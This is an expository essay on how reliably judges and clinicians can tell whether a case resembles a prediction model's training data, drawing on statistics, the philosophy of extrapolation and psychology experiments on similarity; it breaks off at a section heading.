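# Judging whether a new case resembles a model's training cases: how reliable people are and what helps them

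## Why decision makers are asked whether a case resembles the training cases

A statistical prediction model is a formula that developers fit to past cases with known outcomes and then apply to new ones. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or offend again, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill. The evidence for the formula is strongest for cases like the ones it was fitted to. People who act on its predictions therefore often have to make a resemblance judgement, which means deciding whether the new case is enough like those past cases for the prediction to be usable.

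A judge deciding whether to release a 19-year-old before trial might have a score from a risk model built only on defendants aged 25 or over. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created this situation for an experiment on how people use AI advice. They took US Department of Justice records on 40,551 defendants and gave the model seven facts about each, including age, offence type and number of prior arrests, but left out everyone under 25 when fitting it. The older defendants whose records they used to fit the model are its training sample, the set of past cases from which developers build a model.

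A pattern that fits those defendants may fail for a teenager. Suppose that after 25 the risk of breaking the terms of release falls steadily with age. A model that fits a straight line to those ages will extend it down to 19 and produce a high score. A model that sorts people into age bands will put the 19-year-old in its lowest band and produce the same score as for a 25-year-old. Both models may fit the sample equally well, but the sample cannot show which is more accurate at 19 because it includes nobody of that age. Models also often learn features that merely happen to accompany the outcome in the training data, and these can stop being useful once the mix of cases changes, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

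Statisticians treat a training sample as drawn from a wider population of cases, which they call a distribution. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from the same population and out-of-distribution if it does not. The 19-year-old is out-of-distribution because the developers' rule for choosing cases excluded anyone that age. Covariate shift is a narrower idea, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between the features (the recorded facts) and the outcome stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the same symptoms still indicate the same disease.

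An unusual case is one whose features, or combination of features, are rare or absent in the training sample. Such a case is not necessarily out-of-distribution, which means that it comes from a different population than the training cases. A 70-year-old with thirty prior arrests may resemble almost no one in the sample and still come from the same population. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution, without any shift. A case can also be out-of-distribution without looking unusual. A 40-year-old from a county with different bail practices can match hundreds of sampled defendants on every recorded fact and yet come from a different population.

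### Coverage, relation and correctness

The judge's unease about the 19-year-old's score could be about whether the sample contained similar people (coverage), whether the relation that the model learned holds for this person (relation), or whether this particular prediction is right (correctness). These three questions are easy to confuse.

A person with access to the training sample can judge coverage, at least roughly, without knowing any outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how much poor coverage can reduce accuracy. Their models predict from census data whether somebody has a job. One model was trained only on people aged up to 25, who are easy to predict because most are still in school. It was right 66% of the time on the general population, while a new model fitted to more people of all ages reached 73%. In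 a milder version, the sample included too few older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Some gaps in coverage do little damage. When Liu and colleagues left out one gender instead of one age group, the model's accuracy on the two genders differed by only about one percentage point.

Relation is harder to judge, because the link between features and outcome can differ even when the training data cover the new case well. Cai and colleagues also fitted an employment model to people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Someone comparing a Maryland resident with the West Virginia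 sample could have found many close matches and wrongly concluded that the model applied. When the researchers added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

The example was built to produce this effect, so it shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes of this kind as prevalent in tabular data, the rows and columns of records that most risk scores are based on. It attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that influence the outcome).

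Measuring the effect of a changed relation depends on coverage. To measure how much a changed relation has worsened a model's predictions, Cai and colleagues compare its average error in the old and new populations over the same mix of cases. They can do this only for kinds of case that both populations contain. Where the training sample has no such cases, as with the 19-year-old, it provides no evidence either way about the relation. A judge who believes that the model's pattern does or does not extend to teenagers must be relying on something else, such as experience of how teenagers behave on bail.

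The judge ultimately cares whether the prediction is correct, and a "yes" on coverage or relation doesn't guarantee that. Among defendants aged 25 or over, where coverage was best, Liu and colleagues' model was right 68.4% of the time. Its accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for the under-25s, but guessing would have achieved only 50% on the test set, so even for an unfamiliar defendant the prediction was more likely right than wrong. The researchers also chose the age cutoff, and even the random draw of cases, to make the gap between the two groups large.

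Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same distinction for image recognition. They define a model's scope as the set of cases it gets right, and they argue that a safety monitor should detect cases outside that scope rather than cases outside the training distribution. One of their image classifiers was right on about 94% of ordinary test pictures, and on 80% after the researchers brightened the pictures by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture and accepted every ordinary one would discard mostly correct answers and miss the errors on about 6% of ordinary pictures.

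A model's high confidence does not establish that a case resembles its training cases either. Li and colleagues note that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat or a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes both animals from everything else.

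### How institutions hand the question to people

Courts and regulators could in principle decide which cases a model covers before anyone uses it, but they often leave that decision to the user. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court required written warnings in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. One warning states that the tool relies on a national sample and that nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. The court left judges to decide how to act on that warning for a particular defendant.

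In American medicine the task comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Congress decided in 2016 that software advising health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must enable professionals to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how developers can meet this criterion. Among other things, it recommends describing the underlying data so that a clinician "can assess whether the data is representative of their patient population". It suggests including details such as disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. It also recommends reporting validation results, including any patient groups in whom the algorithm's performance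 is untested or varies widely, and alerting the clinician when a patient's own data are missing or look wrong.

The description of the data thus has a legal purpose. The FDA does not regulate software as a device if it meets all four criteria, so the clinician's own review becomes the main safeguard against a bad recommendation. In one of the guidance's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would treat this program as a device despite its large training set, partly because the clinician is not told how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity, and so cannot tell whether the results generalise.

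The recommendation assumes, first, that the clinician has time. The FDA helps make this true by excluding software for urgent decisions, on the ground that haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of a program that predicts future cardiovascular events. It can meet the independent-review criterion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

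The guidance does much less to ensure that clinicians have the skill to compare the described data with their own patients. Its examples simply state that the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies behind a recommendation. Developers may in some cases need to run usability tests, but the criterion sets no level of accuracy that clinicians must reach when they make the comparison. The FDA has made it a condition that clinicians can make the comparison, but the guidance offers no evidence on how well they do it.

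The recommendation also refers to a patient population, whereas the clinician is treating one patient. A hospital's patients may closely resemble the training sample overall even if that one patient resembles hardly anyone in it. This is hard to notice from a typical data description. If it lists the shares of women, people over 80 and people with kidney disease, a reader can see whether each group is well represented, but not whether the sample included any women over 80 with kidney disease. A list of recorded features also can't reveal a problem like the one in Maryland, where the feature that mattered was missing from the data. Validation results can help reveal such a problem if someone has broken them down finely enough. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method for finding subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped sharply, but a human expert still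 has to decide in advance how small a group and how large a drop to look for.

### Consistency and validity

Resemblance judgements can be assessed for consistency and validity. They are consistent if the same person on different occasions, or different people, give the same answer about the same case. They are valid if the model does worse on the cases that people judge to be unlike the training cases.

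Suppose clinicians mark 100 patients as unlike the training sample and 400 as like it. If the model is wrong about 30 of the 100 and 60 of the 400, the marks are informative, because the error rate is 30% among the patients marked as unlike the sample and 15% among the rest. If the model is wrong about only 15 of the 100, both groups have the same error rate, and the marks don't help predict errors even if every clinician in the hospital marked the same 100 patients. A lack of agreement still limits how informative the marks can be, because a clinician whose answer about the same patient changes from one week to the next cannot be tracking the model's errors very closely.

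Guérin and colleagues criticise a benchmark built from human judgements. Its makers asked two people, working independently, to pick out images that did not belong to the categories of a well-known image collection, and kept the images that both had picked. This ensures a form of consistency, but Guérin and colleagues object that images people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a neural network.

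Consistency is easier to study than validity. Researchers need only show the same cases to several specialists, or to one specialist twice, without a model or any outcomes. Psychology experiments on similarity help explain why answers vary, because they show which features people attend to. To study validity, researchers must know the model's prediction and the true outcome, both for the cases that people flagged and for those they did not. Tests of automatic resemblance measures usually provide all this information. Experiments in which people receive AI advice provide the predictions and outcomes, but may not record whether people thought a case resembled the training cases. Liu and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether participants agreed with right and wrong predictions about younger and older defendants. A participant who rejected a wrong prediction about a 19-year-old may have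 noticed that the case was unlike the training cases, or may just have guessed better.

Records from working systems have a different gap. When a judge overrides a favourable score and detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have returned to court. Liu and colleagues therefore had to restrict the Department of Justice data to defendants whom judges had released. Their training sample contains no defendants under 25 and none whom a judge thought too risky to release.

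## What would make a judgement of resemblance correct

A judge who calls a defendant unlike the training cases must have particular features in mind, because every defendant resembles those cases in some ways and differs from them in others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this observation to attack the notion of similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972).

Goodman argues that three definitions of similarity fail. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share every property, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't work either, because every pair shares the same number. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so two things share a property if they belong to the same class. In a world of n things, any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Among ten defendants, each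 pair would share 256 properties, whether their records were nearly identical or opposite.

Goodman argues that a property's importance depends on who is comparing and why. This is his answer to the objection that most of these classes are arbitrary and only important properties should count. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owners care about where it is going. Stating the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but then the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, "these two defendants are similar in being under 25" just means that both are under 25.

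The argument applies to prediction. Goodman imagines measurements plotted as points on a graph and asks where the next one will fall. A point on the straight line through the earlier ones continues the pattern, but so does a point on any other curve through them. Likewise, the straight-line and age-band bail models both treat the 19-year-old as similar to older defendants, but in different respects.

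### Respects that affect the model's error

Goodman accepts that similarity is clear enough once a context has fixed which respects count and how much, and a purpose can supply that context. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, says that a difference between two populations matters for a causal claim if it concerns one of the features that make the claim true. For example, a substance's toxicity depends on the animal's digestive system, so digestive differences matter when someone extends a toxicity finding from one species to another. The question also determines how similar the populations must be. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that a cause may raise an outcome in two populations, but linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. The populations are then similar enough for a claim about the direction of the effect, but perhaps not for one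 about its size.

For someone deciding whether to use a prediction, a feature of the new case matters if it affects the model's error. The case resembles the training sample in this sense if the model's expected error on cases of that kind is not much higher than its error on the training population. How much higher is tolerable depends on how serious a mistake would be. By this standard, age mattered for Liu and colleagues' bail model and gender did not, since only the gap in age coverage came with a large loss of accuracy.

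Whether a judgement of resemblance is correct depends on the model as well as the case. A rule that uses only previous missed court dates might work equally well for people aged 19 and 40, while a formula that extrapolates a linear trend in age might not, even if developers fitted both to the same defendants. Freiesleben and Grote similarly define a machine-learning model's robustness as the stability of a specified target under a specified change. Calling a model robust or a case similar tells readers little unless the target and the change are specified.

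This reply to Goodman settles what "similar" should mean here. It doesn't tell the judge which respects affect the error, or by how much.

### Which group the case belongs to

An expected error is an average over a group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. Suppose a hospital's model errs on 10% of women over 80 and 30% of patients with kidney disease, and its training sample included no women over 80 with kidney disease. A clinician treating such a woman could quote either figure, and the true error rate for patients like her could differ from both.

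Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when the probability of an event depends on how one classifies it and nothing determines which classification to use. The problem affects accounts that define probability as a frequency within a group. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also affect rival accounts, which people often think avoid it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A clinician therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the 10% or the 30% a personal estimate.

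Choosing the narrowest possible group doesn't help much. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, take the case of an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and the death rate depends on which people it includes. Using a statistical model doesn't remove the problem, because the model still groups people, but automatically. Roth and Tolbert cite as evidence the finding that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same individuals.

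They argue that the problem shrinks when somebody makes many predictions. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 30% and another gives them an average of 10%. If the hospital later finds that 120 of them deteriorated, the first model was badly wrong about this group, and its developers can correct it. When two models differ substantially about a large share of the population, the outcomes for that group will be evidence against at least one of them, so the models cannot stay equally well supported. Two equally well-supported models can still differ about an individual such as Alice.

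A hospital can check a clinician's resemblance judgements by counting how often the model's predictions were wrong across all the cases the clinician marked as unlike the training cases. A single judgement is much harder to assess, because it can be reasonable to distrust a prediction that turns out right if the model is wrong about most patients of that kind. It therefore makes more sense to assess a clinician's way of judging over many cases than to call one judgement correct because of one patient's outcome.

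### The extrapolator's circle

A judge with a 19-year-old in court has to decide before outcomes can be counted. To know that this defendant resembles the older defendants in the respects that matter, the judge would need to know how a teenager's record is related to the chance of missing a court date, and a judge who knew that would have little need for the score.

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about applying causal findings from one population to another, such as from laboratory animals to people. Researchers experiment on animals because they can't run the same experiment on people. They then have to show that the animals are suitable stand-ins, which seems to require the knowledge about people that they lack.

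Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, explains it through Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. Researchers knew that aflatoxins cause liver cancer in rats but had not found the same effect in mice, and they wanted to know which animal people resemble. They compared steps in how rats, mice and humans break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of genetic damage as the cells of living rats. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide.

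The method saves work because researchers don't have to trace the whole process in humans. Suppose a cause acts through a chain of steps, A → B → C → D → outcome, and the two species are most likely to differ at B. If the cause can affect the outcome only through D, researchers can skip B and compare the species at D, because any difference at B that affects whether the cause produces the outcome will also show up at D.

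Reiss objects that this answer requires a lot of knowledge about mechanisms, which are hard to learn even in laboratory animals and which researchers often work out long after they have accepted that a cause has its effect. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises an objection more relevant to prediction. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Policymakers, however, usually want to predict the effects of doing something new. For example, free bed nets may have reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. In a region that has never had nets, existing statistics can't show whether people would hang them up or use them for fishing, as has happened elsewhere. A trial there would answer the question, but it would also make the evidence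 from the first region largely unnecessary.

Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity*, rejects the demand that an account of predictive inferences of this kind break the circle, arguing that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when they are good. That account may settle what would justify the judge's reliance on the score, but the judge still has to find out whether its conditions hold for the 19-year-old.

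The circle is less of a problem for users of a statistical model than it first appears, because doubting a prediction takes less knowledge than replacing it. A nurse who knows that a patient takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, has reason to distrust a score that uses a fast pulse as the main danger sign, even without knowing whether the patient is about to deteriorate. Like Steel's researchers, the nurse has checked one step at which a difference is likely to arise. This works only if the nurse knows how the score uses the pulse and how the drug affects it.

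A hospital can also estimate a model's error rate from far fewer cases than it would need to build a model. Two hundred local outcomes are enough to estimate an error rate of 20% to within about six percentage points, but too few to fit a model with dozens of features. As local outcomes accumulate, the imported model matters less, and eventually the hospital could fit its own. Khosrowi therefore describes the circle as a matter of degree and renames it the extrapolator's bind: the more one must learn about the new population to justify using the old evidence, the less the old evidence contributes. With a few hundred outcomes, the hospital can check the imported model but still has reason to use it. The judge has no outcomes for anyone under 25 and can rely only on general knowledge of teenagers.

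### Measures of distance and density

Statisticians have tried to replace the judgement with measures that compare the recorded features of a new case with those of the training sample. In the formulas below, x is the new case and xⱼ is its value on feature j.

The simplest is a range check. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the lowest and highest values of feature j in the sample, the case passes when

aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every feature j.

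This check flags the 19-year-old, because the youngest defendant in the sample was 25. But it looks at one feature at a time, so it accepts any combination of values that are each within range, including combinations that never occurred in the sample. A single unusual training case can also widen a range so much that it excludes almost nothing.

Nearest-neighbour distance deals with combinations by finding the training case closest to the new one:

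d(x) = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / sⱼ)² ).

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for training case i, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of that feature, a measure of how widely it varies. Dividing by sⱼ makes a typical amount of variation in age count as much as a typical amount of variation in arrests; otherwise, one year of age would count as much as one prior arrest. This is also a choice of weights, and the weights don't depend on how much each feature affects the model's error. If the developers add twenty features unrelated to the outcome, two defendants who match on everything important can end up far apart.

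Mahalanobis distance takes into account that features vary together. It measures how far a case lies from the average case, relative to how much the sample varies in that direction:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where μ is the list of feature averages and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Take a model that uses height and arm span, and suppose that the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the sample. Standardise both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With two standardised features and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

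D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

A tall person with long arms, at (1.5, 1.5), has D² = 0.45 / 0.19, or about 2.4, and a distance of about 1.5. An equally tall person with short arms, at (1.5, −1.5), has D² = 8.55 / 0.19 = 45 and a distance of about 6.7. A range check would pass both people, because neither has an unusual height or arm span. If each feature follows a normal distribution, about 13% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations from its average. The second person is unusual because the two values differ by 3. Height and arm span nearly always go together, so the standard deviation of that difference is only about 0.45, and a difference of 3 is 6.7 times that. If the two features jointly follow a normal distribution, about 31% of people lie further out than the first person, and fewer than one in a billion lie further out than the second.

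Mahalanobis distance works well when the sample forms a single cluster around its average. If half the patients in a sample are about 25 and half are about 75, a 50-year-old is at the average age and gets a distance of zero, although the sample contains nobody near that age. Nearest-neighbour distance would show the gap, because the closest patients are about 25 years younger or older.

The density ratio compares two populations instead of measuring how far a case is from one of them:

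r(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common cases like x are in the training population and q(x) is how common they are where the model is now in use. Suppose that people over 80 make up 5% of the training population and 20% of a hospital's patients. Their ratio is 4, and the ratio for everyone else is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The ratio has a direct connection with error that the other measures lack. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes, weighting each training case's error by r(x) gives the expected error in the new population. If the model is wrong about 30% of people over 80 and 10% of the rest, its error rate is 11% in the training population and 14% in the hospital.

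Calculating the ratio, however, requires a sample of the new population as well as the old one. The ratio also gives no usable answer for the 19-year-old, because p(x) is zero and there is no training case to give more weight. And it can conflict with the distance measures. A 70-year-old with thirty prior arrests may be equally rare in both populations, which gives a ratio of about 1, even though the nearest training case is far away. Both results are correct, since the model had little to learn from about such people, but they are no more common now than they were in training.

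People must choose the features for all four measures, and for all but the range check they must also decide how different is too different. Setting that threshold requires outcomes as well as the recorded features, because it depends on how fast the error grows with distance. Goodman makes a related point that laboratory maps of how alike people find different colours or tones create a measure of similarity rather than reflect one that already existed. The same is true of a Mahalanobis distance, and only tests can show how well detectors built on these measures pick out a model's errors.

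The formulas also cover only some of the ways two populations can differ. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels: how common different values of a feature are, how strongly the feature affects the outcome, and whether it affects the outcome at all and, if so, by the same route. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school and harm them in another where classmates stigmatise those who attend. The distance between two pupils with identical records, one from each school, would be zero, but a prediction based on the first school would be wrong in the second.

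### Features that nobody recorded

Differences of this kind often arise because the data leave something out. Goodman describes three glasses: the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look alike because both liquids are colourless, but for someone who is thirsty, the first and third are the similar ones. A measure based only on colour would pair the water with the acid, and no change to its formula could correct that.

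People can sometimes supply the missing fact. In the bed-net example, Khosrowi suggests asking residents, who may be able to say that they would use the nets for fishing. Clinicians see patients walk, hear them talk and meet their families, and a model may have none of this information. The best-known example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, is a man who is predicted to go to the cinema but has broken his leg.

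An unrecorded fact can show that a case is unlike the training cases, or it can add information about a case that resembles them. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model predicts readmission to hospital and nobody recorded whether patients live alone. Among patients with a certain set of recorded facts, 10% live alone, and half of those are readmitted, compared with 20% of the others. The model will learn the average for the whole group, which is 23%. A nurse who discovers that a particular patient lives alone has extra information and can improve the estimate to 50%. But the patient still resembles the training cases, which included many people living alone.

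Now suppose that the hospital uses the model in a district where 60% of such patients live alone. The true average there is 38%, but the model still predicts 23%. The new cases differ from the training sample, and the prediction is too low for the group as a whole, just as the missing education variable made Cai and colleagues' employment model inaccurate in Maryland. The nurse can't tell from one patient who lives alone which of the two situations the hospital is in. That would require knowing how many of the training patients lived alone, which nobody recorded.

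Having more facts also gives people more ways to make mistakes. Since any two cases differ in countless respects, a clinician who wants to reject a prediction can always find a feature that the model left out. People may also rely on the wrong feature when a better one is visible. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most attendants were black and few members were. A white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform, so Franklin's clothes were better evidence than his race of whether he was an attendant. Khosrowi warns that residents who are asked what they would do may misjudge it, or misreport it if they have something to gain.

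### Typical cases predicted badly and unusual cases predicted well

Even a perfect measure of resemblance, with every relevant feature recorded, would not be a measure of accuracy. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error for cases like x has two parts:

E[(Y − f(x))² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − f(x))².

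A model's prediction error has two parts. The first is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same features, which stays the same however many such cases the sample contains. The second is the gap between the true average outcome for those cases and the model's prediction, and this is the only part that poor coverage can increase.

A yes-or-no prediction can be less accurate for a typical defendant than for an unusual one. A typical defendant may belong to a group in which exactly half miss their court date. Even if the model had thousands of similar training cases and gives the correct probability, 50%, any yes-or-no prediction based on it will be wrong half the time. An unusual defendant who has missed thirty court dates may have a true risk of 95%. If the model had no similar training cases and estimates 80%, it is off by 15 percentage points, but the prediction that the defendant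 will miss the date is right 95% of the time. Reiss gives an extreme example of a finding that holds despite large differences between people. Parachutes prevent serious injury so effectively that nobody needs to test them again on a group with more fragile bones.

The previous section called a resemblance judgement valid if the model does worse on the cases that people mark as unlike the training sample. But a clinician could score well on that test without considering the training sample, by marking every patient whose predicted risk is close to 50%. The model will be wrong about many of these patients, but its output already showed that their outcomes were uncertain.

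A stricter test compares predicted and actual rates among the marked cases. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group is within a small margin of the average outcome. Suppose clinicians mark 100 patients whose predicted risks average 50%, and 50 of them deteriorate. The model was consistent with this group, even if many individual predictions failed. If the 100 patients instead have an average predicted risk of 20% and 35 deteriorate, the clinicians have found a group whose risk the model underestimates. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a group, so a hospital would want to repeat the comparison in smaller groups, as long as each has enough patients to give a reliable average.

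## Psychology experiments on how people judge similarity

Judges and clinicians deciding whether a case resembles a model's training cases have usually never seen those cases and have no formula for measuring the similarity. They rely on their ordinary sense of similarity, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly by asking students to compare countries, faces, drawn shapes and short stories. Few of these experiments involved a prediction model, so they suggest which mistakes people might make when comparing a case with training cases but can't show how often people make them.

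### Similarity as distance

An early and still influential theory treats similarity as distance. On this spatial account, people represent things as points in a mental space, and two things seem similar if their points are close together. For animals, the main dimensions of that space tend to be size and ferocity. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that similarity falls exponentially with distance:

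s = e^(−cd),

where d is the distance and c sets how fast similarity falls. If the distances on separate dimensions add up, the similarities multiply. Two animals that match at 0.5 on size and 0.5 on ferocity have an overall similarity of 0.25, and one bad mismatch can make them seem unlike even if they agree on everything else. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, cite evidence from studies of categorisation that people do combine matches and mismatches by multiplying.

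The spatial account predicts that someone comparing a case with a sample they have never seen may neglect how spread out the sample is. They may picture one typical training case, perhaps a patient they remember, and judge the distance to that. Suppose the training patients were 70 years old on average and the new patient is 85. The distance is 15 years whether the ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 5 or 15, but the new patient is three standard deviations from the average in the first sample, which is very unusual, and only one in the second.

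People can take the spread of examples into account when they see it. Heit, in *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction*, discusses diversity effects, in which people generalise more readily from varied examples than from similar ones. When people neglect spread, it may therefore be more because they lack information about it than because they can't use it.

### The contrast model

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that distance is the wrong model for many comparisons. A distance must be the same in both directions, and if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c can't be very far apart. Similarity can break the second rule. In Tversky's Cold War example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

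Tversky proposed instead that people compare lists of features. In this contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here A and B are the sets of features people have in mind for a and b. A∩B contains the features a and b share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much each of the three sets counts, and they can change with the task.

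To test the model, Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs among 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled. Another 40 people listed each vehicle's features. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When Tversky gave more weight to features that more people had listed, the correlation rose to 0.87. Features that come to mind easily therefore seem to account for much of how people judge similarity, although Tversky warned that people may mention a feature often just because it is easy to name.

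In this model of similarity, a feature's salience depends partly on its intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the vividness of an image. Intensity is unrelated to how much a feature affects a prediction model's error. A clinician might therefore give more weight to a patient's striking tattoo than to a slightly abnormal kidney test, even if only the test result is rare in the training sample.

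The contrast model also predicts that people will overlook unusual combinations. In its simplest version, the salience of a set of features is the sum of the saliences of the individual features. If a data description separately lists women, people over 80 and people with kidney disease, a woman over 80 with kidney disease has no features missing from the description (A−B is empty). She therefore seems to fit, even if the sample included no one with all three features.

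### Direction and the set of alternatives

If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of the thing being compared get more weight than those of the thing it is compared with. Suppose North Korea and China share features with a total salience of 5. North Korea's distinctive features have a total salience of 1, and China's have a total of 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

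Tversky found that people's judgments of how similar two things are can depend on which is compared to which. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

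This would matter to a clinician, who sees the patient in full detail but may have only a few lines of text about the training sample. A clinician who asks whether this patient is like the sample gives more weight to the patient's many distinctive features than to the sample's, so the patient may seem more exceptional than he or she is.

The asymmetry in ratings does not appear reliably, however. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students to rate pairs of countries and animals, with each student seeing every pair in only one direction. When the students rated only countries and animals, the average for countries on a nine-point scale was 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. Even the five pairs taken from Tversky's list showed no asymmetry. Ratings differed only in a later experiment that varied the direction within each participant's questions.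 Word order in a question about resemblance is therefore unlikely to matter much. This finding does not bear on how much weight a patient's distinctive features carry, because in the contrast model those features lower similarity in either direction.

People's judgments may depend on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. Tversky had people choose between a well-known pair of countries, West and East Germany, and a less familiar pair, Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose the Germanies, and of those asked which was more different, 70% also chose them. People knew more about the two Germanies, so they could think of more features the countries shared and more that set them apart. A clinician who knows a lot about a patient group might also find good reasons to call a patient both like and unlike it. But when Tversky had people rate pairs one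 at a time, their similarity and difference ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of −0.98, so the effect may be limited to choices between pairs.

Tversky also argued that the set of options changes how much weight people give each feature. When one group of 35 students chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. For another group, Norway replaced Poland, and only 14% chose Sweden while 60% chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation was that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. The obvious division was political when Poland was an option, which put Austria with Sweden, but geographical when Norway replaced it, which put Austria with Hungary.

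A simpler explanation is that people who think of Austria as more like a Nordic country split their votes in the second set, which has two Nordic countries instead of one. In the second group, 14% chose Sweden and 26% chose Norway, so a split vote could account for 26 of the 35 percentage points that Sweden lost.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations. They published their plans in advance, then repeated Tversky's experiments with faces and countries in Dutch and American samples. Participants first chose the most similar option and then ranked all three. A split vote can lower the number of people who choose Sweden, but it can't move Sweden below Hungary in anyone's ranking. In the choices, Evers and Lakens found the same pattern as Tversky but a smaller effect, 0.23 standard deviations. In the rankings, the effect fell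 to 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25. One of the four studies, with American participants judging faces, still showed a clear effect in the rankings. Overall, the evidence that alternatives change perceived similarity in the way Tversky described is weak.

In a related experiment by Tversky, people rated pairs instead of choosing among options, which avoids the problem of split votes. Groups of 30 to 36 people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries. They gave higher ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. Tversky's explanation is that people stop giving weight to a feature shared by everything in view. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a clinician on a ward where every patient is over 80 may stop noticing age, and so fail to see that the training sample contained hardly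 anyone so old.

### How a comparison selects its own respects

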